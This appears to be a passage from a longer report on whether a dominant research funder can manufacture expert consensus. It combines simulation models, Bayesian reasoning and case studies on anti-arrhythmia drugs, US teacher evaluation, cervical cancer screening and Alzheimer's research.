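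Suppose 50 researchers believe a treatment works and 50 doubt it. Their funder renews 80% of the believers' grants in each round and 40% of the sceptics', and anyone who loses a grant leaves the field. After one round there are 40 believers and 20 sceptics. After two there are 32 and 8, and after three about 26 and 3. Believers now outnumber sceptics 8 to 1, although nobody has changed their mind.

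The ratio doubles every round because 80% is twice 40%, so after n rounds it is 2ⁿ to 1. In practice, its growth depends on who fills the empty places and whether rejected researchers can find other money.

| What happens to the empty places and rejected researchers | Believers to sceptics after three rounds |
|---|---|
| Nobody replaces the people who leave | 8 to 1 |
| Newcomers side with the remaining researchers in proportion to their numbers | 8 to 1 |
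| Newcomers split evenly between the two sides | 2.3 to 1 |
| Nobody replaces the people who leave, but other funders rescue half of those who lose a grant | 2.1 to 1 |

The last row shows why a single-funder field is more vulnerable. The main funder is as biased as before, but its bias has much less effect when half of the people it rejects can get money elsewhere.

*Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017) describes a similar case in American heart research in the 1980s. An irregular heartbeat, or arrhythmia, sets off most heart attacks, so many doctors expected drugs that suppressed arrhythmias to prevent heart attacks. Bernard Lown of Harvard, who proposed the idea, warned that the drugs could be dangerous. Researchers around him tested the drugs by counting deaths, which took years. Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle, who were more hopeful, measured whether the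 drugs steadied the heartbeat, which took days or weeks.

Drug companies funded researchers who used the quicker method, and those researchers published a great deal and became influential. The companies arranged a conference on how the US drug regulator should evaluate the drugs, and Morganroth chaired it. Researchers like him wrote textbooks and sat on the regulator's advisory panels. Their method became the default even for scientists without company money. In 1989 a large randomised trial showed that the drugs made patients much more likely to die. By one estimate, the drugs had killed tens of thousands of people, possibly hundreds of thousands.

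The companies didn't need to corrupt anyone. Morganroth had favoured the same method before they hired him, and many company-funded researchers helped to lead the trial that exposed the danger. The companies cancelled Winkle's contracts after he found signs of deadly side effects and began testing the drugs more rigorously. That was still selection, but it was less innocent, because any colleague who heard about it had a reason to keep quiet about similar findings.

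### A model in which money cannot change beliefs

Holman and Bruner answered the possible objection that company money must have swayed these researchers without their noticing. They used a computer model in which funding has no effect on what a researcher thinks.

The model has 20 simulated researchers who compare a drug with no treatment. The drug succeeds 45% of the time and no treatment 50%, so patients do better without the drug. In each round the researchers test whichever option they think is better, share their results and update their beliefs. But their methods differ, and can make the drug look better or worse than it is. The company funds anyone whose method puts the drug's success rate above 48%, and the money lets that researcher run more trials per round.

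Extra trials matter in two ways. Colleagues see more of that researcher's results, and newcomers are more likely to learn that researcher's method. (Occasionally someone leaves, and the replacement copies the method of an existing researcher, with the more productive ones more likely to be copied.)

Even small amounts of company money made the group much less likely to reach the right answer, and larger amounts made it less likely still. If everyone used the same method, the company had no effect, since it had nobody to favour.

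Holman and Bruner then added to their model a public agency that funded the most productive researchers. This made things worse, because the company's money had made its favoured researchers more productive, so they won the public grants as well. The agency helped only when it ignored company-funded work in judging productivity. Many of the company-funded heart researchers also held NIH grants. The second funder in the table above instead rescues people from both sides without looking at their publication records.

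Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto (2023), in *Epistemic diversity and industrial selection bias*, criticised the model for letting the company know in advance how each researcher's method would turn out, which no real funder knows. In their own version, with 100 simulated scientists, the company had to learn by trial and error whom to fund, and it still moved the group away from the truth. When methods varied widely, it could even lead the scientists to the wrong conclusion.

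They also found that a funder who chose scientists at random could counteract the company. This result depends partly on their assumption that the average scientist used a method that leaned towards the truth, so a random choice of scientists leaned that way too. If most of the field had started with a misleading method, random funding would have kept the mistake going.

The model requires only a funder that favours some results over others, whether or not it profits from them. Unlike a drug company, the Gates Foundation gains nothing if a useless treatment succeeds, but a foundation that has publicly committed itself to a goal may still favour some results.

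If the model is right, the effect in malaria research should be stronger on questions that experts can answer in different ways. The IPTi trials mostly used the same method, which left a funder little to select from. Experts have much more choice in how they judge whether the world can eradicate malaria by 2050. One may project current trends and another may assume new inventions, so a funder who prefers an optimistic answer can easily find an honest person, such as Feachem, who already holds it.

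If the funder produces agreement by selecting whom to fund, researchers' views should be about the same before and after their first grant, while the mix of people in the field changes. Those who leave should hold the minority view more often than those who stay. A survey of current researchers cannot detect this because it excludes the people who left.

### Correlated judgement: experts who are wrong together

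Twenty experts who agree seem to provide twenty pieces of evidence. They provide fewer if they tend to make the same mistakes. Statisticians can express this as an effective number of independent opinions:

effective number = N ÷ (1 + (N − 1)r)

N is the number of experts and r is the average correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. The effective number is how many independent experts would give an average estimate as accurate as the one from these N experts. If the N experts were independent, the variance of their average (a measure of how far it tends to be from the truth) would be one expert's variance divided by N. Correlation multiplies that by 1 + (N − 1)r, because shared errors don't cancel out.

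Twenty experts with r = 0.3 count as 20 ÷ 6.7, or about three, independent experts. Forty count as only 3.15, and no number of them can count as more than 1 ÷ 0.3, or about 3.3. Adding one expert whose errors are unrelated to those of the original twenty would raise the total from about three to about four, if the outsider weights the opinions properly.

In this formula, r is the correlation between experts' errors, not between their opinions. Two astronomers' agreement that the Earth goes round the Sun doesn't show that their errors are correlated. Estimating r requires looking at questions that later evidence has settled and checking whether the experts who were wrong were wrong in the same direction.

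Experts' opinions can become correlated without a common funder. In *Beliefs and Social Networks* (2025), a survey of research on how beliefs spread, the philosopher Kevin Zollman explains how this can happen even among people who reason perfectly well. In his example, a bag contains mostly red or mostly blue marbles. People take turns drawing three marbles in private and announcing which colour they think is more common. Each person hears the earlier announcements but doesn't see the earlier draws.

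Suppose the first person draws two reds and a blue, and announces red. The second draws two blues and a red. She knows that the first person saw at least two reds and perhaps three, which slightly outweighs her own draw, so she also says red. The third and fourth people each also draw two blues and a red, but they follow the others. All four have said red, although seven of the twelve marbles they drew were blue. Economists call this an information cascade. Zollman reports that groups in laboratory experiments largely behaved as the theory predicts, though some individuals relied more on their own draws, which helped the people after them.

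A large funder can make such chains more likely by holding the meetings where researchers hear each other's conclusions, or by giving a few people prominent roles. In two experiments that Zollman describes, a group's final estimate leaned towards the first guesses of its best-connected members, who didn't have to know more than the others.

People who rely on the same source can be misled in the same way. In 2004, ten experts who relied on the Ifakara trial would all have been too optimistic about IPTi, whoever paid them.

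When experts' judgements are correlated because they share training or data, their private opinions should match their public ones. They should also share mistakes that differ from those of experts from another tradition, and their reasons should trace back to the same few studies.

### Can researchers share results too freely?

Zollman also studied whether a field can go wrong because its members know too much about each other's work. *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007) simulates researchers who know that an old drug works 50% of the time but are unsure whether a new one is slightly better or slightly worse. The new drug actually works 50.1% of the time. Researchers use the drug they think is better and learn from their own results and those of the colleagues they are in contact with.

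But researchers learn nothing about the new drug by using the old one. If an unlucky run of results persuades everyone to go back to the old drug, nobody collects the data that could correct the mistake. If everyone sees every result, a bad run reaches the whole group at once. When each researcher hears only from two neighbours, a few will probably miss it and keep testing the new drug. Zollman found that groups with fewer connections were slower but more often right, a result philosophers now call the Zollman effect.

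*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) repeated the simulation with a much wider range of settings. The effect appeared mainly when there were few researchers, little data and two nearly equally effective drugs. With ten researchers each running 1,000 trials a round, it shrank to less than two percentage points when the new drug worked 51% of the time, and it disappeared at 52.5%.

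Random variation helps explain this. In 1,000 trials, chance typically moves the success rate by about 1.6 percentage points, which is 16 times the difference between Zollman's two drugs. Almost half of all batches therefore make the worse drug look better. If the better drug had a success rate of 52.5%, only about one batch in 20 would.

Sharing was also less risky in larger groups. With 100 researchers and Zollman's original drugs, the fully connected group reached the right answer in 99.12% of runs, compared with 100% for the group in which people heard only from their two neighbours. But the fully connected group took an average of 20 rounds and the other took 1,977, a very long delay for a gain of less than one percentage point.

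Later work broadly supports the idea that difficulty matters. *Temporal Network Epistemology* (2022) reports 10,000 simulations for each type of network. Groups settled on a wrong answer only in isolated cases, all of them when everyone was connected and the problem was hard. In a 2025 survey, Zollman also says that differences of opinion bring little benefit on easy problems. He cites several experiments with people in which limiting information sometimes helped a group because its members tried a wider range of solutions.

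Real examples are harder to find. Philosophers often cite stomach ulcers, most of which are caused by a bacterium that Robin Warren and Barry Marshall discovered in the 1980s. In the usual story, scientists dropped the bacterial theory after 1954, when a prominent specialist named Palmer examined 1,180 people and reported no bacteria in their stomachs. His method could not detect the kind that causes ulcers.

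Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021) checked this in *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease* by searching articles from the decade before Palmer's study. Words containing "acid" appeared about 15 times per article, and words containing "bacter" less than once every two articles. Researchers had already largely given up on bacteria, so Palmer's result can't have been the main reason they did. Radomski and colleagues also point out that when a false result spreads widely, it reaches more people who could spot the error. The search covered only English-language articles, but it removes the best-known historical example of the Zollman effect.

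In malaria research, the effect is most plausible for rare harms. The early IPTi trials recorded too few severe skin reactions to show whether the treatment was safe, so any consensus researchers reached on safety at that point could easily have been wrong.

A single funder can cause the same kind of harm even if researchers don't communicate. In Zollman's model, the mistake lasts because everyone stops testing the new drug. If one funder pays for nearly all the tests and loses interest, the tests also stop, even if some researchers still believe in the drug. The funder could prevent this by paying a few people to keep testing an unpopular idea. Rosenstock and colleagues likewise prefer stubborn researchers and stricter standards of evidence to keeping scientists uninformed.

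### Self-censorship: doubts that stay private

Attaran was alleging self-censorship when he spoke of "group think". Self-censorship can make a divided field look united even if only a few people do it. Suppose 12 of 20 experts support a policy and 8 doubt it. If 4 of the doubters say nothing, outsiders hear from 12 supporters and 4 doubters. If those 4 instead endorse the policy publicly to stay on good terms with the funder, outsiders hear from 16 apparent supporters and 4 doubters.

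This silence can then lead more doubters to keep quiet. A doubter who hears only four others object may conclude that she is in a small minority and has probably missed something. If she keeps quiet too, the next doubter hears even fewer objections.

This can happen without any punishment if people expect the funder to punish them. The administrator who called eradication "the new marching order" apparently did. Incentives to agree also changed people's behaviour in a laboratory version of the marble experiment, cited by Zollman, in which Hung and Plott varied what they paid people for, such as guessing correctly or matching the rest of the group.

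Self-censorship is in principle the easiest of the four to test for because, unlike selection and correlated judgement, it makes people say different things anonymously than they say under their own names. Their criticism should also increase when they retire, move to another funder or learn that the funder has changed its mind. Comparing grantees with other researchers is less conclusive, since rejection by the funder could be either a cause or a result of a researcher's criticism.

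### Reviewers with linked funding

Kochi attributed the agreement to scientists' grants depending on one another's, which gave each scientist a reason to protect the others' work. The effect depends on how many potential reviewers have such ties. Suppose a specialty has 40 people qualified to judge a proposal, and 11 of them depend on the applicant's funder. Three reviewers picked at random will all be independent 37% of the time. If 24 of the 40 depend on that funder, the figure falls to 6%.

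Instead of picking at random, a careful organiser could fill the panel from the remaining 16. But those 16 would have to review everything, and some would be the applicant's former students, co-authors or competitors. This fits Kochi's complaint that independent reviews were becoming hard to get, which is weaker than saying they had become impossible.

Sharing a funder can also give reviewers a reason to be harsh, because when the budget is fixed, every grant to a colleague leaves less for them. Kochi's argument works when researchers gain or lose funding together, as they may in a partnership developing one vaccine or a consortium promoting one treatment. It works less well for two laboratories that compete in the same annual round.

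Reviewers linked to a group will probably score its proposals higher than independent reviewers do. That could be honest enthusiasm, since people usually join a project because they believe in its approach. A better test is how they score an outside team that uses the same approach. If they score that team just as highly, they probably believe in the approach. If they score only their partners highly, money is the more likely reason. A funder or agency that keeps its reviewers' scores could run this comparison.

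### How much should agreement persuade an outsider?

A health minister who hears that malaria experts agree on something usually can't check their reasons. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, shows how much she should learn from the agreement itself:

new odds = old odds × (probability of agreement if the claim is true ÷ probability of agreement if it is false)

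Suppose the experts would agree with probability 0.9 if the claim were true and 0.3 if it were false. Their agreement then triples the odds that the claim is true. If they would agree with probability 0.8 even if the claim were false, their agreement multiplies those odds by only 1.125. The table shows what this means for a minister who initially thinks the claim is equally likely to be true or false.

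| | Experts seldom agree on false claims | Experts usually agree anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of agreement if the claim is true | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Chance of agreement if the claim is false | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Her confidence after they agree | 75% | 53% |
| Her confidence after they fail to agree | 12.5% | 33% |

So she needs to ask how likely the experts would be to agree if the claim were false, and she can do that without deciding whether they are honest. Each of the four mechanisms can make such agreement more likely. In the extreme case, where the field ends up with whatever view its funder holds, the agreement of twenty experts gives her no more evidence than the funder's opinion alone.

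She learns more when experts in a dominated field disagree than when they agree. In the right-hand column, agreement raises her confidence by three percentage points, while disagreement lowers it by 17. For the same reason, criticism from someone who depends on the funder deserves more attention than praise. Greenwood's warning against concentrating entirely on eradication is an example.

An outsider who judges a claim by how many experts agree can badly overestimate the evidence for it when the experts aren't independent. If an expert is right two times out of three, that expert's support doubles the odds that the claim is true. Three independent experts who agree multiply the odds by 8, and twenty multiply them by about a million. But if the effective number of experts among the twenty is only three, the factor is nearer 8. This estimate is rough because the formula for the effective number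 applies to averages, not votes.

Nobody can look up these probabilities for a real field, but a panel's past behaviour gives some idea of them. WHO's expert group showed that it could say no when it refused to recommend IPTi in 2007, so its later approval is more informative.

### When the evidence is good

Researchers may also agree because the evidence is good, and a funder may back them for the same reason. If the funder in the example of the two camps had renewed grants according to whose earlier predictions had come true, the believers might still have kept 80% of their grants and the sceptics 40%. The field would stand at the same 8 to 1 after three rounds, and an outsider would be right to trust it.

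The experts probably all supported SMC, the seasonal treatment, because it worked so well. The foundation had paid for many of the studies, but its influence adds little to this explanation. Simulations by Rosenstock and colleagues support the same conclusion, since almost every group found the better option when the difference was clear.

Some of what looks like bias in company-funded research may also come from good evidence. Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto cite reviews that found company-sponsored studies more likely to favour the sponsor's product, although their methods were at least as good as those of other studies. They suspect that subtler choices explain this, such as comparing a drug with a weak rival or not publishing bad results. But companies have reason to pay for large trials only when a drug already looks promising, which would produce more favourable results without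 any bias.

One way to tell good evidence from a funder's influence is to look at how the funder reacts to disappointing results. The companies dropped Winkle when he reported danger. The Gates Foundation, by contrast, declined to pay for the rollout of RTS,S, its own grantees' vaccine, after the results were modest.

The order of events can also help show whether a funder was following a consensus. The foundation called for eradication when many specialists thought it unrealistic, so it can't have been following one. But falling deaths may have persuaded some of those specialists later.

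Results from researchers with other funders are even more useful. Most of the later IPTi trials found similar benefits whether or not the Consortium funded them, so the researchers' eventual agreement that IPTi has a modest benefit probably comes from the evidence.

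## What do other fields show about concentrated funding and agreement?

Simulations can show how one funder might mislead a field, but not how often it happens. The evidence from outside malaria consists of individual cases and a few statistical studies. In American school reform, the Gates Foundation was a major backer of a policy that later failed to raise achievement. In cervical cancer screening, critics quoted Kochi's memo against an alliance the foundation funded. In Alzheimer's research, scientists complained of something much like a cartel, although the field's funding came from many sources.

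### Teacher evaluation in American schools

Until about 2009, American schools rarely reviewed their teachers and rated nearly all of them satisfactory. Researchers had found that some teachers raised test scores much more than others. Reformers wanted schools to use value-added models to rate teachers. These models compare pupils' scores with the scores predicted from their earlier results. Reformers also wanted schools to use the ratings in decisions about pay, tenure and dismissal.

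The foundation paid for both research and advocacy. After a meeting with the Harvard researcher Thomas Kane, it committed $60 million to studying how to measure effective teaching, according to Harvard Magazine (2025). The research was meant to inform the evaluation policies that states were then developing.

In *Singing from the Same Hymnbook*, Sarah Reckhow and Megan Tompkins-Stange studied this advocacy. They examined the tax documents of the Gates Foundation and the Broad Foundation, another large funder of school reform, interviewed foundation officials, and read grantees' congressional testimony. They also recorded which research the witnesses cited and looked for reports cited by more than one of them, according to Stanford Social Innovation Review.

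From 2008, both foundations moved money from local education groups to national advocacy organisations. Anthony Cody, a former teacher and critic of the Gates Foundation, quotes the study's main numbers. Grants to local non-profits fell by 59% after adjusting for inflation, while grants for national advocacy grew by 140%, to nearly $60 million in 2010. The share of witnesses testifying on teacher quality who had Gates funding rose from about 15% in 2003 to nearly 60% in 2011.

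At those rates, two witnesses picked at random would both have been grantees about 2% of the time in 2003 and about 36% of the time in 2011. So when two organisations recommended the same reform to Congress, they were much more likely in 2011 than in 2003 to both be grantees of the same funder. Many of the witnesses also cited the same few reports. A foundation insider told the researchers that "you pretty much know what the report is going to say" before work on such a report begins.

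But these figures don't show that a grant changed anyone's testimony. The foundation also funded large think tanks such as Brookings and the American Enterprise Institute, which Congress might have invited anyway. A better test would compare what the same organisation told Congress before and after its first grant.

*Building Consensus* (Galey-Horn, Reckhow and colleagues, 2019) follows the change in opinion through 200 congressional hearings held between 2001 and 2015. The researchers coded which policies each speaker supported and linked speakers who supported the same ones. Under President Bush, speakers widely favoured holding schools accountable for results, but few wanted to hold individual teachers accountable. Under President Obama, teacher accountability became central. The researchers associate the change with "idea brokers", people who connected policy proposals, giving potential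 allies a package to support.

Interest surged in 2007, when Democrats took control of Congress and hearings began on renewing the main federal schools law. The foundations redirected their grants a year later. Tompkins-Stange (2016), in *What Gates and Broad Could Have Learned From Ford*, reports that both foundations had advocated such policies since they were founded around 2000, so they may have helped bring about the surge. Still, they seem to have backed a growing movement rather than started it.

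The hearings are also a poor record of dissent. Witnesses so rarely opposed specific policies that Galey-Horn and colleagues left those statements out of their analysis. They also had no formal measure of how consistently their coders worked. They can show that supporters converged on a set of policies, but not how many experts had doubts.

The federal government had far more money to offer than the foundations. In 2009 the Obama administration announced Race to the Top, a $4.35 billion grant competition that rewarded states for using student results to evaluate teachers. That is more than 70 times the advocacy grants of 2010. States were short of money in the recession, so they had a strong reason to adopt the reforms whatever their experts believed. The two influences partly overlapped, as another foundation insider told Reckhow and Tompkins-Stange that the foundation's support had "greatly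 affected" some of the administration's early education policies. Reckhow (2016), in *More than Patrons*, adds that several large foundations shared the agenda, so the field did not strictly have a single funder.

### What the school reforms achieved

The foundation also tested the ideas directly in a programme called Intensive Partnerships for Effective Teaching. From 2009, three school districts and four groups of charter schools rated teachers on classroom observations and pupils' progress, then used the ratings in training, pay and promotion. The programme cost $575 million, of which the foundation paid $212 million, according to Valdosta State University's *Gates’ Teacher Effectiveness Initiative Fell Short, Study Finds*.

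The foundation paid two research organisations, RAND and the American Institutes for Research (AIR), to evaluate the programme. According to AIR's *The Intensive Partnerships for Effective Teaching*, schools got better at evaluating teachers, but the programme had little effect on students. The 2018 final report, *Improving Teaching Effectiveness*, by Stecher, Holtzman and colleagues, concludes that a dramatic improvement would probably require attention to many other factors.

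Some specialists drew a milder conclusion. In Education Next's *What Have We Learned from the Gates-Funded Teacher Evaluation Reforms?*, the economist Matthew Kraft argued that the most useful findings were about how the sites carried out the reforms. The Shanker Institute's *The Rise and Fall of the Teacher Evaluation Reform Empire* lists an article titled "Why Teacher Evaluation Reform Is Not A Failure". Results from seven sites could not settle what the reforms would do across the country.

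Kraft later helped answer that question in *Taking Teacher Evaluation to Scale* (Bleiberg, Brunner and colleagues, 2023), a study of the reforms that 44 states and Washington, DC, carried out between 2009 and 2017. Because states started in different years, the researchers could compare changes in test scores between states that had begun a reform and states that had not.

They found no effect on average, and their estimates were precise enough to rule out even small gains. They could exclude a gain of 0.015 standard deviations in mathematics, which would move a pupil from the 50th percentile to about 50.6, and a gain of 0.009 in English. They also ruled out an increase of one percentage point in high school graduation or college enrolment. States with more rigorous systems did no better. The working paper had not been peer reviewed, but its acknowledged funders were the Spencer Foundation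 and a federal research institute, not the Gates Foundation.

Schools had applied the reforms gently. They rated fewer than 1% of teachers unsatisfactory and rarely dismissed anyone for poor performance, and where states linked pay to ratings, the bonuses were often only a few hundred to a thousand dollars. Even in the economists' own simulations, dismissing 10 to 20% of the newest teachers would have raised achievement by only about 0.01 to 0.02 standard deviations. Bleiberg and colleagues estimate that public schools spend about $2 billion a year on evaluation.

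The experts still had some evidence for their optimism. Rigorous evaluation had improved results in several large city districts, and Bleiberg and colleagues found gains in a select group of places that people later held up as models. Reformers assumed these results would hold nationwide, much as early supporters of IPTi relied on the Ifakara trial.

The foundation paid for the evaluation that reported the programme's failure, and in 2016 its chief executive called its experience in education "a challenging lesson". Education Week (2013), whose publisher receives Gates grants, printed criticism of how the foundation had summarised its research on effective teaching. Jay Greene of the University of Arkansas objected that the summaries promoted classroom observation even though it was costly and generally correlated only weakly with teachers' later performance.

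This case is good evidence that a funder can make support for a policy look broader than it is. It is weaker evidence that the funder caused the mistake, because both political parties also supported the policy and federal money encouraged it. Teachers' unions generally opposed using test scores in this way, and the results support doubts about the benefits. But the unions also had members' jobs to protect, so in 2009 an outsider had reason to discount their objections.

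### Cervical cancer screening: critics who were mostly wrong

A Pap smear is a sample of cells from the cervix that a laboratory worker examines under a microscope for signs of cancer or its early stages. A newer test detects human papillomavirus (HPV), which causes nearly all cervical cancer. In visual inspection, a cheaper method, a health worker applies vinegar to the cervix and looks for abnormal patches.

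In 1999 the Gates Foundation gave $50 million to establish the Alliance for Cervical Cancer Prevention, which studied alternatives to Pap smears for poor countries. In *Lessons Learned From Successful Papanicolaou Cytology Cervical Cancer Prevention*, Suba and Raab (2011) quoted Kochi's warnings about a "cartel" and wrote that similar warnings "appear appropriate" for cervical cancer. They accused the foundation of betting on new technology before anyone had properly investigated why screening failed in poor countries, and argued that the bet had biased the Alliance's research.

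Some of Suba and Raab's complaints were specific enough to check. Several studies had compared Pap smears read in local laboratories with HPV tests sent to American or European laboratories, which gave the HPV test an advantage. The test cost $20 to $30, too much for wide use in a poor country. They also objected to a large Alliance trial in India in which one group of women received no screening.

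But they were far from neutral. Both were pathologists, the specialists who read Pap smears, and they had spent years helping Vietnam introduce the test. Their group asked to meet the foundation's global health directors in 1999 and 2002 and was turned down both times. In 2006 the group asked the foundation for money to improve the quality of Pap screening in Vietnam, and the foundation replied that it would consider such a project only for HPV screening.

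Suba and Raab's evidence from Vietnam was also thin. Cervical cancer in Ho Chi Minh City fell 45%, from 29.2 cases per 100,000 women in 1998 to 16 in 2003. But figures for 2000 to 2002 were missing, and the rate had not fallen further since 2004. Suba and Raab acknowledged that the organised programme had probably reached too few women to explain the whole drop, and that screening may not have caused it. They also chose their own programme as the successful example and compared the foundation and its Alliance with it.

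In the Indian trial, significantly fewer women died of cervical cancer in the group offered HPV tests than in the group offered Pap smears. This was awkward for Suba and Raab, who answered that the Pap smears had detected disease just as well, so the difference in deaths must have come from follow-up care or from differences between the groups.

Later trials made that explanation harder to defend. In *Efficacy of HPV-based screening for prevention of invasive cervical cancer*, Ronco and colleagues (2014) followed 176,464 women in four randomised trials. The trials took place in European programmes with good laboratories, where Pap smears should have performed well. HPV screening still gave 60 to 70% more protection against invasive cancer than Pap smears.

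The evidence on the HPV vaccine is clearer. In *HPV Vaccination and the Risk of Invasive Cervical Cancer*, Lei and colleagues (2020) studied about 1.7 million Swedish girls and women and found that those vaccinated before age 17 had an 88% lower rate of cervical cancer than the unvaccinated. In England, Falcaro and colleagues (2021) found an 87% reduction in cervical cancer rates among women offered the vaccine at 12 or 13. Cancer Research UK, not the Gates Foundation, paid for the English study.

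| What Suba and Raab argued in 2011 | What has happened since |
|---|---|
| HPV tests are unlikely to improve much on Pap smears | Pooled European trials found much better protection, and WHO has recommended HPV tests as the main screening method since 2021 |
| HPV vaccines may fail to prevent cancer | Large studies in Sweden and England found reductions of nearly 90% in women vaccinated young |
| HPV vaccines will probably need booster doses | WHO has accepted a single dose for girls since 2022 |
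| Visual inspection is hard to do consistently well | In 2021 WHO advised programmes that used it to move quickly to HPV tests |

Under WHO's guidance, countries with good Pap smear programmes should continue them until HPV testing is ready, and laboratories can still use cell samples to decide which HPV-positive women need treatment.

The Gates-funded side was right on the main scientific questions. Suba and Raab had a stronger case on priorities than on the science. A country that waits ten years for a better test leaves women unscreened in the meantime, and proof that the new test works better doesn't settle whether the wait was justified.

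They also raised a fair question about the foundation's investments. In 2006 the foundation gave $27.8 million to promote HPV vaccination in Vietnam, India, Uganda and Peru, while its endowment held between $100 million and $1 billion of shares in Merck, which makes one of the vaccines. Stuckler and colleagues report that the foundation sold 8.1 million Merck shares in 2009. Owning the shares was a conflict of interest even though the vaccine worked.

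An outsider can't assume that people who defy a large funder are right. Suba and Raab had little to lose by their criticism, since the foundation had already refused them money, and the criticism favoured the method they practised. The same objections would have deserved more weight if they had come from a scientist inside the Alliance.

### Alzheimer's research: a "cabal" with many funders

Alzheimer's disease is the most common cause of dementia. According to the amyloid hypothesis, which John Hardy and Gerald Higgins set out in Science in 1992, the disease begins when a protein fragment called beta-amyloid builds up in the brain. The strongest evidence for this is genetic. Some families carry mutations that affect how the body makes amyloid, and people who inherit them develop the disease young. A rare mutation found in Iceland reduces amyloid and protects against the disease.

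Over the next 25 years, a series of drugs designed to reduce amyloid failed in trials. In 2019 the journalist Sharon Begley published *The maddening saga of how an Alzheimer's 'cabal' thwarted progress toward a cure for decades* in STAT, a health news outlet. Researchers with other theories told her that supporters of the amyloid theory had made it hard for them to win grants and publish in leading journals. Their complaint resembles Kochi's, and the word "cabal" is close in meaning to his "cartel".

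But no private foundation dominated Alzheimer's research. Drug companies spent billions of their own dollars on amyloid, while governments and charities in several countries paid for academic work. American university scientists did depend heavily on the NIH, so funding was more concentrated in academic research than in the field as a whole. Peer review at the NIH protects applicants from the preferences of one official, but it doesn't protect applicants who challenge a theory that most of the qualified reviewers hold.

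The companies' behaviour suggests that the belief was sincere, because they kept testing the theory even though they stood to lose enormous sums if it was wrong. Shared training and evidence explain their persistence better than fear of a funder does.

Misconduct also played some part. In 2022 Science reported evidence that someone had manipulated images in an influential 2006 Nature paper about one form of amyloid, and Nature retracted the paper in 2024. The retraction weakened the case for that form, but the genetic evidence did not depend on it.

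By then, two antibodies that clear amyloid from the brain had slowed the disease. Van Dyck and colleagues gave 1,795 people either lecanemab or a placebo for 18 months (*Lecanemab in Early Alzheimer's Disease*, 2023). On an 18-point scale of symptoms, patients on the drug worsened by 1.21 points and those on the placebo by 1.66. The drug slowed decline by 27%, but the difference was less than half a point. Brain scans showed swelling in 12.6% of patients on the drug and 1.7% of those on the placebo.

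In *Donanemab in Early Symptomatic Alzheimer Disease*, Sims and colleagues (2023) reported similar results from a trial of 1,736 people. Donanemab slowed decline on the trial's main scale by 22% overall and by 35% in patients with less advanced disease.

Specialists still disagree about whether patients notice a benefit of this size. In June 2025 NICE, the body that advises England's health service on which treatments to fund, concluded in draft guidance that neither drug was worth its cost. In November 2025 the drug company Novo Nordisk announced that semaglutide, a diabetes and obesity drug that doesn't target amyloid directly, had failed to slow Alzheimer's in two large trials.

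The antibody results suggest the amyloid hypothesis was at least partly right, though removing amyloid has helped much less than its supporters once hoped. The critics may be right that other ideas deserved more money sooner. If so, a field can become too narrow even without a single dominant funder, and adding funders won't necessarily help when they all consult the same experts.

### Statistical studies of tight communities

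In *Centralized scientific communities are less likely to generate replicable results* (2019), Danchev, Rzhetsky and Evans tested whether close-knit groups of scientists produce less reliable results. They took 51,292 published claims that a particular drug or chemical raises or lowers the activity of a particular gene. They compared these with results from a separate programme that had tested many substances on human cells using one standard method.

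Claims from a single paper matched the programme's results 19% more often than chance. Claims that several papers had reported matched 45.5% more often than chance, with a margin of error from 22% to 74%, so repeated claims were more likely to match on average.

For 2,493 claims with at least two published findings, the researchers measured how much the papers overlapped in authors and methods. Claims from centralised communities, where the same people contributed to many of the papers and used similar methods, held up less often than claims from independent teams with varied methods. This is consistent with the idea that scientists who work together tend to make the same mistakes.

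Danchev and colleagues studied research communities and did not compare claims by how many funders had paid for the research. A dominant funder could centralise a community by putting its grantees into one consortium, but it could also pay separate teams to check each other's results. The programme's results are also an imperfect test of the claims. A gene may respond differently in a living animal than in a dish of cells, so some claims that didn't match those results may be true.

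In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin studied what happens when a field suddenly loses a leading figure. They identified 452 eminent American life scientists who died while still active in research, and compared the small subfields where they had worked with similar subfields whose leading scientist had lived. Because the deaths were mostly unrelated to the state of the research, the comparison works somewhat like an experiment.

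After a scientist's death, their former collaborators published less in the subfield, while publications by people who had never worked with the scientist rose by a little over 8%. The newcomers drew on different earlier research, and their papers were disproportionately likely to become highly cited. The effect on the number of papers was modest, but outsiders evidently had good ideas that they were not pursuing in the subfield while its leader was alive.

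Few of the scientists were editing journals or sitting on grant panels when they died, so they can't have kept many outsiders away by rejecting their papers and proposals themselves. Outsiders may have preferred not to challenge a famous person in that person's own field. But newcomers were slower to enter fields where the dead scientist's close collaborators held such positions. This finding comes closest to Kochi's complaint, because it concerns allies who judge other people's proposals and papers. It still doesn't involve a dominant funder, since these scientists mostly relied on the NIH both before and after the death.

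A famous scientist and a dominant funder may discourage outsiders in similar ways. But an outsider can enter a subfield against its leader's wishes if someone else will pay, while many projects can't start without the main funder's money. The effect of a dominant funder could therefore be larger than 8%, or smaller if the funder deliberately supports newcomers.

Direct research on the number of funders is hard to find. More research covers how widely funders should spread their grants among scientists. Aagaard, Kladakis and Nielsen (2020) reviewed it in *Concentration or dispersal of research funding?* and found that most of the arguments favoured spreading money more widely. That is a separate question from how many funders a field has, because one foundation can support a thousand laboratories.

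### Cases become known because they went wrong

Journalists have little reason to write an exposé about a field in which one funder backed a good idea, the experts agreed and the treatment worked. Teacher evaluation attracted years of study because it was expensive, controversial and disappointing, and Begley wrote about Alzheimer's research after decades of failed drugs. The seasonal malaria treatment SMC came close to being an example of such a success, and it is much less famous than Kochi's memo.

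This can make dominant funders look dangerous even if they do no harm. Suppose 20 out of 100 fields have a dominant funder, and 10% of fields go badly wrong whether or not they have one. That makes two failures with a dominant funder and eight without. A failure involving a rich foundation makes a better story, so suppose writers cover 80% of the first kind and 20% of the second. On average, they will describe 1.6 failures of each kind. Half of the published cases will then involve a dominant funder, although only a fifth of the fields have one and those fields fail no more often than the rest.

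The cervical cancer case came to attention differently, through critics who expected the funder to be wrong. That makes it a useful counterexample, but one case can't show how often such critics are mistaken. Many researchers who disagree with a funder never publish their complaint, and others may be proved right so quickly that nobody remembers the argument.

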